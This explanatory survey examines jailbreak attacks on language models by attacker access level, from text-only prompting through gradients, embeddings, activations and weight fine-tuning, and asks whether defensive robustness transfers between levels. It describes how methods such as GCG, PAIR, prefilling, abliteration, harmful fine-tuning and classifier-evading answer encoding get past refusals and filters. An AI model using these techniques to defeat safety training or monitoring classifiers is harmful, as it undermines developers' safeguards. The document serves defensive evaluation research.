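# Attacker access levels in jailbreak defense research and whether robustness transfers between them

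## What attackers can see and change in a language model

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model further, adding filters around it, or changing how it runs. Researchers test each defense against an attacker with a particular access level, meaning what the attacker can observe and change. Access can range from only typing messages into a chat window to downloading the model and changing any number in it. The access level determines which attacks are possible, so a defense that holds at one level may not hold at another.

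*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a structured survey of the field, formally defines the ordinary jailbreak. A model $M$ maps prompts to responses. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt $P$ that the model would normally refuse, turns it into a different prompt $P'$, and succeeds if a judge rules that the response $M(P')$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The attacker in this definition can change only the prompt, but one with more access can change $M$ instead.

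### One request, from text to reply

When someone sends a harmful question to a chat model, the software around the model first joins the question to other text, usually a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and markers that separate the speakers' turns. A tokenizer then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

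After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The first words of a reply therefore influence all the later ones. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one request to the next.

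Developers set a model's weights by training it to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In refusal training, those examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with useful answers so that the model does not refuse everything. The resulting refusals depend on the same weights, embeddings, activations and probabilities as any other reply, rather than on a separate mechanism, so an attacker can interfere with them at any stage of producing a reply.

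### The levels, from text to weights

The weakest attacker can only send text to the model and read its finished replies, with no access to scores or internal states. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls this setting "generation only". The attacker can still experiment with prompts, but studies allow different numbers of attempts. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) allows arbitrary prompts over many queries, while *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) allows one submission of each constructed request, though the attacker may use other models to write it. In the PAIR attack, a second language model, run by the attacker, writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and revises the prompt. PAIR often needs only a few dozen queries, according to *Amnesia* (2026). TAP also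 uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, but it explores a branching tree of versions and drops the weak ones.

Some APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model) expose a little more than the reply. Microsoft documents an option, logprobs, that returns the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. When the model refuses, these can help an attacker distinguish a prompt that almost worked from one that did not come close. A second option, logit_bias, lets the user add a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before the software picks the next token. The extreme values ban the chosen token or force it.

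Prefilling requires about the same level of access. The attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them. According to Anthropic's API documentation, if the last message in a request has the assistant's role, the response continues directly from that message. Anthropic once recommended the feature for ordinary work, such as skipping preambles and enforcing output formats, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. An attacker can use it to start the reply past the point where a refusal would normally come.

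Closed providers have been withdrawing these options. On a page from the time of OpenAI's o3, Microsoft lists both logprobs and logit_bias as unsupported on reasoning models. In a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user says an error from the same restriction is expected for the GPT-5 series. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February, does not support prefilling, and a prefilled request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can return an error. This level of access therefore matters less for the newest closed models than for earlier ones, but it remains fully available to anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

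"Black-box access" usually means sending inputs and seeing outputs, and "white-box access" means seeing the model's internals, but papers classify access to token probabilities differently. Nasr and colleagues call it black-box, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it gray-box, and *SelfGrader* (2026) classes access to logits as white-box. A claim of "white-box robustness" can therefore refer to an attacker who saw a few scores or to one who could retrain the model. An attack may also use only part of the access it is given. AutoDAN, which *One Leak Away* (2025) classes as white-box, guides its search with loss values, which measure how unlikely the model is to produce the reply the attacker wants.

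An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, which measures how a small change in each number would raise or lower a chosen output. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a token-level attack that uses gradients to search for a short string of tokens that makes an agreeing reply likely when added to a harmful request. Nasr and colleagues estimate that searching for a 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. Trying every possible string is infeasible because there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

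Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable in practice when searching for attack prompts. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, because tokens are discrete and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. GCG, which uses gradients, needs white-box access to some model to find its attack string, but using that string requires only the ability to send a model text.

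An embedding-level attack drops the requirement that the input be text. The attacker leaves the weights alone and optimizes the vectors that the model receives, which need not match any token in the vocabulary. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, write the objective as

$$\min_{e_{adv}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, e_{adv}),\, y\big)$$

Here $e$ stands for the embeddings of the harmful request, $e_{adv}$ for the attacker's added vectors, $\|$ for joining the two, $F$ for the model and $y$ for a reply that complies. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives $y$ a high probability. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the size of $e_{adv}$ because they wanted to test the worst case. Against the open models of early 2024, their attacks, optimized for one request at a time, succeeded on 100% of requests for every model but Vicuna, where the one-token version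 reached 99.4%. The scoring favored the attacker because it counted a request as broken if any of several attempts worked, and it judged success by checking for refusal phrases. The exact success rates are therefore less well supported than the finding that such attacks need little computation. A year later, Che and colleagues found that their embedding, activation and weight attacks took less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

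An activation-level attack edits the vectors passed between layers while the model runs. The edit can be a perturbation optimized like the one above, or a simple, fixed change, as in abliteration, which removes an internal direction associated with refusal. *Amnesia* notes that an attacker can get that effect either during a run or by editing the weights once, so activation-level and weight-level attacks overlap.

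Weight-level attacks change the model's parameters, and the change persists for every later request. The most common is fine-tuning on examples of harmful compliance, which in effect reverses refusal training. Full fine-tuning of a large model needs a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less because it freezes each selected weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, which hold far fewer numbers than $W$. The model then computes with $W + BA$. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on innocuous data can also weaken a model's safeguards, even unintentionally.

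Tampering, in the narrower sense, covers attacks on activations and weights. Che et al. and Hossain et al. use a wider sense that includes embedding attacks, so a model that withstands "tampering" in the wider sense may have been tested only against perturbed inputs.

### Fine-tuning through the provider

Provider-run fine-tuning falls between the API and full weight access. The attacker uploads training examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the attacker then queries the resulting model. The attacker can change the weights only by choosing the data and perhaps a few settings, and has no access to the weights themselves or to gradients, embeddings and activations.

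The provider can screen fine-tuning data, but attackers can try to evade the screening. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that hide a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones, or that use data crafted to avoid being flagged while still producing harmful behavior. According to Che and colleagues, a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples could jailbreak GPT-3.5.

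OpenAI is phasing out this route for self-serve customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access to the self-serve platform on May 7, 2026, and those without recent use of a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. After that, they will have the intermediate level of access only through models they have already tuned, which will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

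### Which deployments give which access

The same model can sit at different levels depending on how people reach it.

| Deployment | What the attacker observes | What the attacker can change | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat service or API | Replies; on some APIs, token probabilities | The prompt; on some APIs, token scores or the start of the reply | The model, filters, query limits, accounts |
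| API with provider-run fine-tuning | The same, from a model tuned on the attacker's data | The same, plus the weights indirectly, through training data | All of the above, plus screening of the data |
| Downloadable weights | Everything inside the model | Prompt, embeddings, activations, weights | Nothing once the attacker has a copy |
| Stolen weights | Everything inside the model | Prompt, embeddings, activations, weights | Nothing in the stolen copy |

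The last column matters because a closed service can include safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model generates output, and that can pause the output for several seconds or block it. An attacker with the weights runs the model without these classifiers. If a closed service resists a jailbreak because a classifier caught the output, that result is weak evidence that the model would resist it on its own.

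Downloadable weights also rule out some types of defense. Hossain and colleagues sort defenses against harmful fine-tuning by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. The second and third types need a provider who controls the process. When attackers fine-tune downloaded weights on their own computers, no provider has that control, so the developer can rely only on defenses built into the weights before release.

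Even when a model's weights are open, though, some attackers lack white-box access. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* assumes text-only access even for open models because many people reach them through someone else's hosted endpoint. That assumption is realistic for the hosted service but leaves out anyone who downloads the weights. If a closed model's weights are stolen and leaked, outsiders gain the same access as they would from an open release. Che and colleagues therefore list leaked models, along with open and fine-tunable ones, as reasons to test against tampering.

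### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Most papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the attack obtained a harmful answer. In the notation of *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, lightly adapted,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of requests, $M$ the model and $C$ a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe response. The judge is often another language model, GPT-4 in this case.

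The ASR formula leaves several choices open. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* gives its judge only the response, while Xu and colleagues also supply the original harmful request. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* counts partly harmful answers as successes. The number of attempts also matters, and Schwinn and colleagues saw one success rate rise from 68.5% to 100% when they queried the model repeatedly during the optimization and counted any success. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, re-evaluated identical outputs and found that the ASR changed with the description of the harmful behavior they gave the judge. They also warn that a low ASR can mean the model was unable to carry out a disguised request, not that it was safe. An ASR therefore depends on the model, attack, defense, sample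 and judge together, and two papers' figures for "the same" attack may not be comparable.

Studies in this literature often use two standard tools, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. HarmBench is a benchmark for automated attacks and refusals, but Hossain and colleagues point out that it covers only attacks through the prompt. StrongREJECT grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, which separates useful harmful answers from vague ones. Attacks on the weights require a further check because a damaged model may comply with every request but lack the knowledge to answer usefully. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the most harmful result among attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%.

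The main defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the model behaves safely under them. Because the developer has full access to the model, these attacks can use any level of access, including levels that users of the finished product will never have.

A low ASR after such training may still mean little if the test attacks were old or generic. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defense under test. Nasr and colleagues built adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. One was RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt to the input. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning broke it on 98% of attempts, and a gradient-based attack on 96%. Nasr and colleagues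 caution against ranking the 12 defenses by these numbers, since the test setups differed. The result still matters for any claim that robustness transfers between access levels, because a defense that only looked robust at its own level has no robustness to transfer.

### Two meanings of transfer

Robustness transfers when a model that withstands attacks at one access level also withstands attacks at another. For example, if a developer trains a model against perturbed embeddings and it then also withstands typed jailbreaks, robustness has transferred from the embedding level to the text level. Whether robustness transfers can be determined partly by logic, because some access levels include others, and partly by experiment.

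An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and also works on another. An attacker can run GCG on an open model and paste the resulting string into a closed one, and *Amnesia* reports that such strings often work there. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that embedding attacks do not transfer this way, because each model has its own embedding space and a closed API accepts only text. *One Leak Away* considers transfer between related models, where the attacker cannot query the target but has the public pretrained model it was fine-tuned from.

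A defense may stop every attack string borrowed from other models and still fail against a search run on the defended model itself. The low ASR on borrowed strings then reflects poor attack transfer between models, and it is no evidence that the defense's robustness transfers to an attacker with gradients.

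## When robustness at one access level should imply robustness at another

Robustness at one access level sometimes logically implies robustness at another. An attacker who controls a model's embeddings can do everything a text-only attacker can, and more, because every typed prompt reaches the model as embeddings. So if no choice of embeddings produces a harmful answer, no typed prompt can either.

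### The nesting argument

Write $A_\ell$ for the set of all attacks open to someone at access level $\ell$. Let $h(x,a)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ on harmful request $x$ produces a harmful answer, and 0 if it does not. The worst-case success rate at that level is

$$R_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A_\ell} h(x,a)\Big]$$

which is the share of requests that at least one attack in the set can break. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gave a similar definition for machine learning models in general, with the maximum taken over all inputs within a fixed distance of the original one.

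For a single model, the sets of attacks nest:

$$A_{\text{text}} \subseteq A_{\text{token}} \subseteq A_{\text{embedding}} \subseteq A_{\text{activation}} \subseteq A_{\text{weight}}$$

Any text becomes a token string, although typing cannot produce every token string, since the tokenizer may split the same characters differently. Each token has a fixed embedding, so a token string is a single point in embedding space. Someone who can overwrite the vectors at every layer can also overwrite the ones that enter the first layer. Someone who holds the weights can leave them unchanged and run the model on any embeddings or activations. Since a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller,

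$$A_{\text{narrow}} \subseteq A_{\text{wide}} \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{narrow}} \le R_{\text{wide}}$$

If $R_{\text{wide}}$ is zero, $R_{\text{narrow}}$ must be zero too. Provider-run fine-tuning fits only partly into this chain. It includes text access, but a customer who can fine-tune through an API cannot feed in arbitrary embeddings, and someone who controls only the embeddings cannot fine-tune.

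The inequality is sound, but its premise is hard to satisfy. An attacker with unlimited control of the weights could replace them with those of a model that never learned to refuse, so $R_{\text{weight}}$ is 1 for every model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the same point about image classifiers, which should all fail if the attacker can change the image without limit. Developers therefore have to restrict the wide attacker before robustness is possible, and the wide set may then no longer contain the narrow one.

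### A training radius that reaches no other token

Adversarial training on embeddings uses a restriction of this kind. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, compared two sets of changes to a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens. In lightly adapted notation, they are

$$T_{\text{suffix}}(x) = \{\delta : x;\delta \in \mathcal{V}^{\,n+m}\}, \qquad T_{\text{cont}}(x) = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times k} : \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

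The suffix attacker appends any $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The continuous attacker moves each of the $n$ existing $k$-dimensional embeddings by at most $\epsilon$. Xhonneux and colleagues trained with $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1, measured relative to the average size of the model's token embeddings. The set of inputs the continuous attacker can produce does not contain the suffix attacker's set, because the continuous attacker adds no positions and moves the existing embeddings only slightly.

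A toy example in two dimensions shows what this kind of training can guarantee. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with embeddings at the corners of a square: $a$ at (0, 0), $b$ at (1, 0), $c$ at (0, 1) and $d$ at (1, 1). The developer trains the model to refuse the one-token request $a$, and to keep refusing when an attacker moves its embedding by up to 0.05. If the training works perfectly, the safe region is a disc of radius 0.05 around $a$. The nearest other tokens, $b$ and $c$, are one unit away, or 20 times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who swaps $a$ for another token.

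A model that refuses everywhere in the square would behave perfectly on every point this training covered, and it would withstand all token swaps. A model that refuses only inside the disc would do equally well on those points but withstand no swaps. How the training generalizes determines which model the developer gets. A longer prompt would not change this, because the limit applies to each token separately. Training around all four tokens would cover every token, but so would ordinary training on the four unperturbed tokens, and the discs would still fill less than 1% of the square.

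Real vocabularies can have gaps like this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbor. Distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart and the median distance was 0.106, while the perturbations under study ranged from 0.001 to 0.002, too small to turn one token into another. The ratio of perturbation size to gap may differ in the chat models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, since they scaled their radius to the size of the embeddings and not to the gaps between them.

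A mathematical guarantee around each token has the same limit. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a robustness bound from how little a model's behavior changes near its token embeddings. The bound does not cover attacks that greatly change the number of tokens or randomly capitalize letters so that the tokenizer splits words differently, because those changes take the input outside the certified radius.

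Embedding training can still protect against text attacks, but the evidence has to come from experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues framed their work as a test of whether robustness "extrapolates" from embedding attacks to text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved a bound linking the two for simplified linear models and also trained real LLMs at a radius of 0.05. GCG's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84.6% to 12.6%, a large improvement consistent with protection that generalizes well but not completely.

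Training in the wider space is not always better than training on text, either. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested both against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injected text, optimized them for five or ten steps, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore the modified injections. Across six configurations, the attack success rate on text injections was between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 98.1% with no defense and 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks, which took less compute. Using ten steps instead of five lowered the success rate every time, but in one configuration it also cut the MMLU-Pro score from 45.2% to 25.9%. The result may not hold for jailbreaks, but it is a reason not to assume that a wider training space gives more protection.

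### Measured success rates and the worst case

The nesting argument concerns the best possible attack at each level, whereas an experiment runs only a few. If $S_\ell$ is the set of attacks that a tester actually tries, the measured rate is

$$\hat{R}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in S_\ell} h(x,a)\Big] \le R_\ell$$

A measured success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case. The measured rate $\hat{R}_{\text{narrow}}$ can be above or below $\hat{R}_{\text{wide}}$, because a tester may search the narrow set more effectively than the wide one.

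Suppose two teams test one model on the same 100 harmful requests. The first optimizes embeddings for a few steps with a poorly chosen step size and succeeds on 12. The second spends weeks adapting text prompts to the defense and succeeds on 64. The model is no more resistant to embedding attacks than to text attacks, despite the first team's lower count, because an attacker who controls the embeddings can look up the vectors for each of the 64 successful prompts and feed those in. If 5 of the first team's 12 requests are also among the 64, the two teams have together shown that an embedding attacker can succeed on at least 71.

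| | Text attacker | Embedding attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that some attack can break (unknown to the teams) | 80 | 100 |
| Requests broken by the team testing that level | 64 | 12 |
| Requests known to be breakable from both teams' results | 64 | 71 |

When reporting results for a wide access level, it is sensible to count every success from the levels inside it, using the same model, requests and judge. A ranking based on the middle row mostly reflects how hard each team tried.

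Reported attacks with narrower access sometimes do better than those with wider access. Che and colleagues measured how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions about hazardous biology under different attacks. Before any defensive training, its score was 0.75 under the best input attack and 0.71 under the best tampering attack. Someone with the weights could also have used the input attack, so the best attack at the wider level must reach at least 0.75. The gap was larger for the circuit breaker defense, which Nasr and colleagues broke with text prompts on 100% of attempts, although its original evaluation had put the success of embedding attacks on one model at 9.6%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised that 9.6% to 100% with a better search.

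More information can even make a particular search less effective. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. Their gradient-free token search succeeded on 88.0% of 50 harmful requests after 100 steps. When they used gradients to choose the candidate tokens, the average success rate fell to 42.7%, with three runs ranging from 4% to 82%. An attacker with gradients can ignore them, so the lower figure shows a weakness in the gradient-guided search, not the strength of the defense. Extending the gradient-free search to 500 steps raised its success rate to 99.3%.

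Chen, Wei and colleagues describe measured white-box robustness as an upper bound on true worst-case robustness and a conservative estimate for attackers with less access. The upper bound always holds, but the conservative estimate is safe only if the white-box search is at least as good as anything the weaker attackers will run. The group's gradient experiment shows that testers cannot assume this.

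Testers can look for signs of a failed search. Athalye and colleagues listed several for image classifiers, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, random guesses that succeed where gradients fail, and success rates that stay flat when the attacker may make larger changes. Seven of the nine published defenses they examined relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and attacks that worked around this broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Schwinn and Geisler similarly treated high robustness to unlimited embedding attacks as a warning sign, though they allowed that results from other fields might not carry over directly to language models.

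Randomness can also hide weaknesses. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested defenses that randomly alter the prompt before a safety detector reads it. Their attack could add 20 tokens and left measured robustness above 60%, but they expected the true figure to be quite low. They therefore also computed certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For a GPT-4o detector that averages its verdict over randomly altered copies of a prompt, the proof covered changes to about two tokens on average. A certificate supplies the premise the nesting argument needs, but this one covers only attackers who can change very few tokens, and it applies to the detector rather than to the model behind it.

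### Partial protection of the weights, and filters that disappear

An attacker with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful or harmless text, delete some weights, or edit out a refusal direction. A defense trained against one kind of fine-tuning covers only the weight settings that this kind of fine-tuning can reach, and a direct edit may produce others. Che and colleagues found that even LoRA and full fine-tuning, two versions of the same basic attack, differed in how well they worked against the same models.

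This also weakens the case for transfer down to the text level. In a typical fine-tuning test, the evaluator changes the weights and then asks plain harmful questions, whereas a text jailbreak changes only the prompt. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so a model could pass the fine-tuning test perfectly and still fail against a cleverly worded prompt. For the nesting argument to apply, the developer would also have to test the model, both before and after fine-tuning, on every prompt a text attacker could write.

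Filters cause a different problem, because an attacker who holds the weights can run the model without them. The term "white-box" can obscure this. In the experiments of Chen, Wei and colleagues, the attacker knew everything about the filter, but the filter was still running. Robustness in such a test would imply that the hosted service is robust against attackers who know less, but it would provide no evidence about the unfiltered model.

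A filter that can only block answers cannot make a robust model less robust, so true robustness of the bare model would carry over to the hosted service. Measured results are less reliable here too. The attack by Chen, Wei and colleagues succeeded against the filtered system only 8.0% of the time when they optimized it on the bare model, but 88.0% of the time when they optimized it on the whole system. Without the second test, the 8.0% figure might have looked like strong evidence for the filter.

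### From a narrow level to a wider one

Robustness to the narrower attacker does not logically guarantee robustness to the wider one. Even if $R_{\text{narrow}}$ is zero, $R_{\text{wide}}$ can be anything from 0 to 1. In the toy example, a model could refuse at all four corners of the square and comply at every other point. It would withstand every token attack, but even the smallest change to an embedding would break it. Carlini and colleagues state the general rule that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, "but not the other way around".

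Language models show gaps of this kind. Che and colleagues used representation rerouting to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. Under the best of five input attacks, the model scored 0.28 on four-option questions, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. That result alone would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but under the best tampering attack the model scored 0.66, almost as high as the original model's 0.70.

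Failure at a wide access level does not prove failure at a narrower one. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes embeddings that disrupt a reasoning model but stop working when the attacker replaces them with the nearest real tokens, because the replacement moves the vectors further than the attack can tolerate. A text attack might still exist, but the embedding result alone does not show that one does. However, a single successful text prompt proves that the model is vulnerable at every wider level where the attacker can run the same model on the same input.

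## What published defenses and benchmarks assume about access

A paper on a jailbreak defense usually contains a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Some papers explain how these assumptions limit their results, while in others readers have to infer the limits from the attacks tested.

### Threat models that papers state

In their survey, Xu and colleagues allow the attacker more access than most papers do. They cover white-box and black-box attackers, and they let black-box attackers develop attacks on a surrogate, which is another model the attacker controls. Of the 34 attacks in their catalog, 25 need only queries to the target, three also need a surrogate, and six need white-box access. They exclude fine-tuning, prefilling and access to the training data because they want to study "jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behavior".

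The assumed attacker can therefore read every weight but cannot change any of them or write the first words of a reply. Someone who has downloaded the model can do both. The restrictions do fit someone who uses a downloaded copy to search for an attack string and then sends it to a company hosting the same model. But for people who run the model themselves, the survey's success rates are only a lower bound, because such attackers can use prefilling as well as every attack in the catalog.

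Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses and 19 attacks and assumed much less access. Their attacker sends a single malicious prompt, with no earlier conversation, and sees only the text that comes back. They included GCG and four other attacks that they class as white-box, but only as strings the attacker had already prepared on a different model. On GPT-4o, the GCG strings succeeded on 15% of requests within 15 queries, compared with 7% for plain requests with the same budget. SeqBreak, a template that disguises the request, succeeded on 98% within 36 queries, compared with 8% for plain requests. The extra queries barely helped the plain requests, so they probably don't explain the gap between SeqBreak and GCG.

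Luo and Han write that techniques from this restrictive setting remain applicable in less restrictive ones. That is true of attacks, by the nesting argument, but not of the defenses they tested. Those defenses all screen the input, rewrite it or screen the output, and an attacker with the weights can skip those steps. Luo and Han also chose the five attacks for their defense tests by how well each worked on undefended models, so an attack designed to evade a particular filter might do better.

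Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, likewise assume an attacker who submits text and sees only the final outcome. Their defense converts the prompt into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone, and compares the two versions. A disguised request tends to lose pieces along the way, and the mismatch raises an alarm. A second check reads the original prompt directly, and the user sees no part of the reply until the defense has reached a verdict. Yin and colleagues write the attacker's goal as

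$$\sup_{Q} \Pr\big[\mathrm{DEF}(Q) = \text{Pass} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{JUDGE}(R) = \text{True}\big]$$

where $Q$ is the prompt, $R$ the model's response, $\mathrm{DEF}$ the defense's verdict and $\mathrm{JUDGE}$ the ruling on whether the response is harmful. The attacker has to get past the defense and also get a harmful answer from the model. With Qwen2.5-72B running the checks, the defense cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench prompts from 29.3% to 10.0%, and on a set of attacks disguised as code from 15.2% to 0.1%. It wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless requests. Without the checks, the first condition disappears from the formula and the higher rates apply.

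### What benchmarks leave open

JailbreakBench and HarmBench each give researchers a standard set of harmful requests, but neither set determines the attacker's access. Luo and Han combined JailbreakBench's 100 requests with HarmBench's judge and allowed the attacker only text. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench with an attack that also read token probabilities, and against one defense they used gradients as well. Reporting that a defense "was tested on HarmBench" therefore doesn't specify what access the attacker had.

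Nor does a list of requests test changes to activations or weights unless the evaluator adds them, as TamperBench does.

Both benchmarks also test a model in one default condition, according to *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. That study prepared each attack with the default system prompt, then reran the identical attack with a system prompt that gave the model one of five ordinary personality descriptions, holding everything else fixed. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. The largest increase was from 2% to 58%, on Llama-2-7B. The success rate could also fall, as it did from 54% to 2% for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful requests with no attack never succeeded under any of the prompts.

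Control over the system prompt is itself a form of access, which customers building on an API usually have and users of a finished chat product usually don't. These personality prompts had nothing to do with safety, so an attacker who chose a system prompt deliberately could presumably do at least as well. The study provides little evidence about how the access levels compare, because it used only one attack each for text, token probabilities and white-box access, and any difference could come from the particular attack.

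### Defenses aimed at strange-looking text

Several early defenses respond to a specific weakness of GCG, which produces strings that look like gibberish. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Random-looking strings score far higher, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold.

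The filter is therefore suited to stopping a token-level attacker who ignores how the text reads. It has little to detect in PAIR's prompts, which another language model writes in ordinary prose. A token-level attacker who knows about the filter can also restrict the search to more probable strings. The gradient-free search by Chen, Wei and colleagues got past a filter of this type.

SmoothLLM relies on the fact that changing a few characters can break an optimized string, such as one produced by GCG. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority outcome. But a jailbreak in plain English usually remains readable after a few typos, as a harmless request does. Yin and colleagues caution that such methods may depend on their assumptions about the perturbations.

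In robust prompt optimization (RPO), the developer uses gradients to find a string that, when added to the prompt, keeps the model safe on a collection of existing and automatically generated attacks. The defender therefore needs white-box access, but the string is optimized only against the attacks in that collection. When Nasr and colleagues broke RPO, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the string and those that worked without it.

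Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave out all three defenses. Adversarial training methods such as R2D2 avoid this problem by changing the model itself.

### Classifiers around a hosted model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's more ambitious defense for hosted models, in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output as it appears. Developers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content, then use it to generate synthetic training examples. The defense is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs many answers, so such a strategy is more useful to them than a trick that works once.

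*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Both methods can make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

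Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the input. They paid people to attack the systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. The older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. At the older rate, about four would be expected in 226,000 queries, so that comparison alone is weak evidence of improvement. A two-stage version that uses less compute had five in 569,000. Together, the two newer systems had about half as many as expected at the older rate, which is stronger evidence, although the later test used different questions and rewards.

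The final system adds linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations as it generates text. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model. The defender uses activation-level access but the testers had only text access, so the result provides no evidence about an attacker who could alter the activations or switch off the probes.

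Text-only access can also be enough to defeat strong classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) then fully automated the search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. Their attack uses one bit of feedback from each query, whether the classifier flagged it. It works through intermediate targets of increasing difficulty and chooses test cases near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small improvement in the attack is easiest to detect.

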